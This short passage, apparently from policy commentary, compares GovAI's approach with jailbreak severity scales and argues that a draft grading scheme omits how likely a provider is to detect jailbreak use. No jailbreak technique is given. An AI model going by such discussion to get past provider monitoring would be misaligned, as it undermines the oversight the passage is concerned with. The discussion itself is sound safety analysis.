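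GovAI's approach and the severity scales complement each other, but a provider can't use one in place of the other. The four questions in Anthropic's draft don't cover how likely the provider is to catch someone using the jailbreak, so two companies could give the same jailbreak the same grade even if one would ban anyone who used it within the hour and the other never reads its logs.
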